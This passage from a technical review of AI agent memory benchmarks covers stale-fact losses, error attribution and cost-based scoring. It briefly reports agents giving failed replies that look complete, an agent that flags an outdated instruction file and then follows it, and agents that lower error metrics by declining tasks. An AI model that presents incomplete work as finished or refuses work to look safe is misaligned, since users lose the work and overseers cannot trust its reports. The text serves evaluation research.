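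Of the four, only revision concerns stale facts, but the other three can produce wrong answers that look the same. AgingBench therefore pairs facts that change with facts that never do, and tests both with questions worded the same way, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?"

The table shows the average losses over 18 histories for seven of the ten memory systems with GPT-6 Luna. The last column uses the older GPT-4o mini instead.

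| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search of the raw history | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

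Plain search and MemoryOS lost no facts, but they often gave an outdated version. The two systems that relied on summaries gave fewer outdated answers but lost many facts that had never changed.

The columns have to be read together. A system that had forgotten everything would score 0% on revision because it would have no outdated value to give. In the last row, only about 4 of the 144 sampled facts were still in memory at the end, so that row's interference score means very little.

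Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best at everything, and their results support this. But with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the trade-off nearly disappears for two designs. The notebook's four losses were 1%, 3%, 4% and 0%, and SimpleMem's were 0%, 4%, 6% and 0%.

A better language model helps mainly when the memory system relies on that model. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna raised the notebook's accuracy on unchanged facts at session 50 from 19% to 87%. With plain search, where an embedding model picks the passages, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62%.

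Upgrading an agent's model can cause it to lose stored facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had built from the latest session and a summary, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had continued. A team should therefore rerun its memory tests whenever it changes the model, even if the new model is better at other tasks.

Questions about a fact's history were harder than questions about its current value. When its prompt contained the full history of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna gave the current value of a fact with 30 versions 83% of the time, but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. An agent needs that number to estimate how often a price changes, so its software should keep a running count.

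Zhu and colleagues also turned their questions into tasks. The user asked for an email to "my current nutritionist" about a meal plan instead of asking who the nutritionist was. Accuracy fell across the systems they tried. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the systems asked the user for the missing name in only a minority of them.

AgingBench's test items seem sound. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, answered 99.0% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its prompt. In an audit, the same model flagged 3.7% of the items in use as ambiguous or faulty. The benchmark's main limitation is that users mention every change in conversation, so it can't test whether an agent rechecks its stored facts.

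### Finding the step that failed

To find out where a wrong answer comes from, Zhu and colleagues ask each question under three conditions. In the first, the memory system works as usual. In the second, a perfect search returns every stored record that contains the right value or a competing one. In the third, the model gets the original passages from the conversation instead of the system's own records. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

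- retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁
- writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂
- error in using the evidence = 1 − *A*₃

In one test case, the user has a budget app called PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank, and someone named Alex has an app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank.

A perfect search corrected the answer for three of the six. In one case, plain search had found the sentences about both banks but not the one that said CoinWatch was Alex's. The sentence about StarlingBank began with "It", so the model thought it was about PennyTrack.

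The other three systems gave the right answer only when given the original passages. Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and no record linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so better search couldn't have fixed the problem.

Researchers who inspect a store directly should read the text of each record rather than rely on its label. In an older release of Mem0, Murshed found that the top result was current for 91.3% of questions when judged by its record number, but for only 57.3% when judged by its text. When Qwen2.5-14B made the decisions, an update could attach a new label to a record without rewriting the old text.

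Judging a search only by its top result can also be misleading. Murshed compared memory methods in pairs, and in 13 of 42 comparisons the method that scored better on this measure gave worse final answers. When Murshed instead scored methods by how often their top five results mixed current and outdated versions of a fact, this happened in only 2 comparisons.

The third condition doesn't separate judgement from action, but a researcher can do so by copying the session just before the agent acts and asking the copy which value is current. If the copy names the Seattle address, the agent misjudged the evidence. If it names Portland but the parcel goes to Seattle, the agent judged correctly but didn't act on its judgement, as when Claude Code pointed out that an instruction file was outdated and then followed it. The researcher asks a copy so that the question doesn't remind the original agent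 to be careful.

After a silent change, neither the store nor the conversation contains the current value, so none of the three conditions would help. The researcher can instead make the agent recheck the stored value. If the agent then acts correctly, its mistake was failing to check. If it still acts wrongly, either the source was wrong or the agent ignored the result, and the researcher can tell which from the log of tool results.

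### A scoring example

Suppose a test has 100 decisions, 20 of which rest on stale facts. Acting on a stale fact costs $10. Each check costs $1 and always supplies the right value. An agent that never checks loses 20 × $10 = $200, and one that always checks spends $100.

A third agent makes 40 checks, which include 16 of the 20 stale facts. It spends $40 on checks and loses $40 on the four it missed, for a total of $80. Accuracy alone would rank it below the agent that always checks, because it gets 96% of the decisions right instead of 100%. The ranking depends on how much harm a stale action does:

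| Agent | Correct decisions | Total at $2 per stale action | At $10 | At $15 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 80% | $40 | $200 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Always checks | 100% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Makes 40 checks | 96% | $48 | $80 | $100 | $240 |
| Checks only the stale facts | 100% | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The agent in the last row needs perfect labels, so its result shows how much a better choice of checks could still save. Of the other three agents, the selective one costs least when a stale action costs between $2.50 and $15, and it ties with the agent that always checks at $15.

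The ranking also depends on the proportion of stale facts, which the researchers chose. The selective agent checked 80% of the stale facts and 30% of the valid ones. If only 2 of 100 decisions rested on stale facts, which might be more typical of ordinary use, checking at the same rates would cost about $35 on average at $10 per stale action. Never checking would cost $20. Researchers should therefore report results separately for changed and unchanged facts, so that designers can recalculate the total for their own case.

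As in training, refusals need a penalty too, or declining every task would cost nothing. A full report needs at least these figures:

- The stale-action rate is the share of decisions resting on a stale fact in which the agent acted on the old value. For the selective agent it is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and not 4 out of 100. *The Memory Trust Gap* also reports the change in accuracy compared with no memory, since following a stale note does more harm when the agent would otherwise have been right.
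- Wrongful rejections are the share of valid facts that the agent discarded or refused to use.
- The cost of checks should include failed ones and count questions to the user separately.
- The share of actions completed shows whether the agent stayed safe by doing less. When Yadav's model could decline, ordinary search led to stale answers for only 5% of the questions about configuration values, instead of 35%. Similarly, AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions in its main test, but an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases.

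Each figure also needs a range. If an agent catches 16 of 20 stale facts, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 58% to 92%. With 40 checks, the selective agent's expected total could be anywhere from about $56 to $123, so this one test can't show that it beats checking everything. With ten times as many decisions and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about $70 to $92.

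Those extra decisions have to come from different tasks. Repeating one task ten times mostly measures how consistent the agent is, so Ren and Zhang calculate their ranges by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. Even then, small differences may not be meaningful. In their comparison of 11 methods on 100 tasks, the agent with perfect labels scored 70.7% after a change and their standard method scored 71.7%, a difference of three attempts in 300.

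Testing many systems at once makes chance findings more likely. In *When Does Memory Help?*, stale records appeared to lower one memory system's success by 20 points (p = 0.013), but the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.
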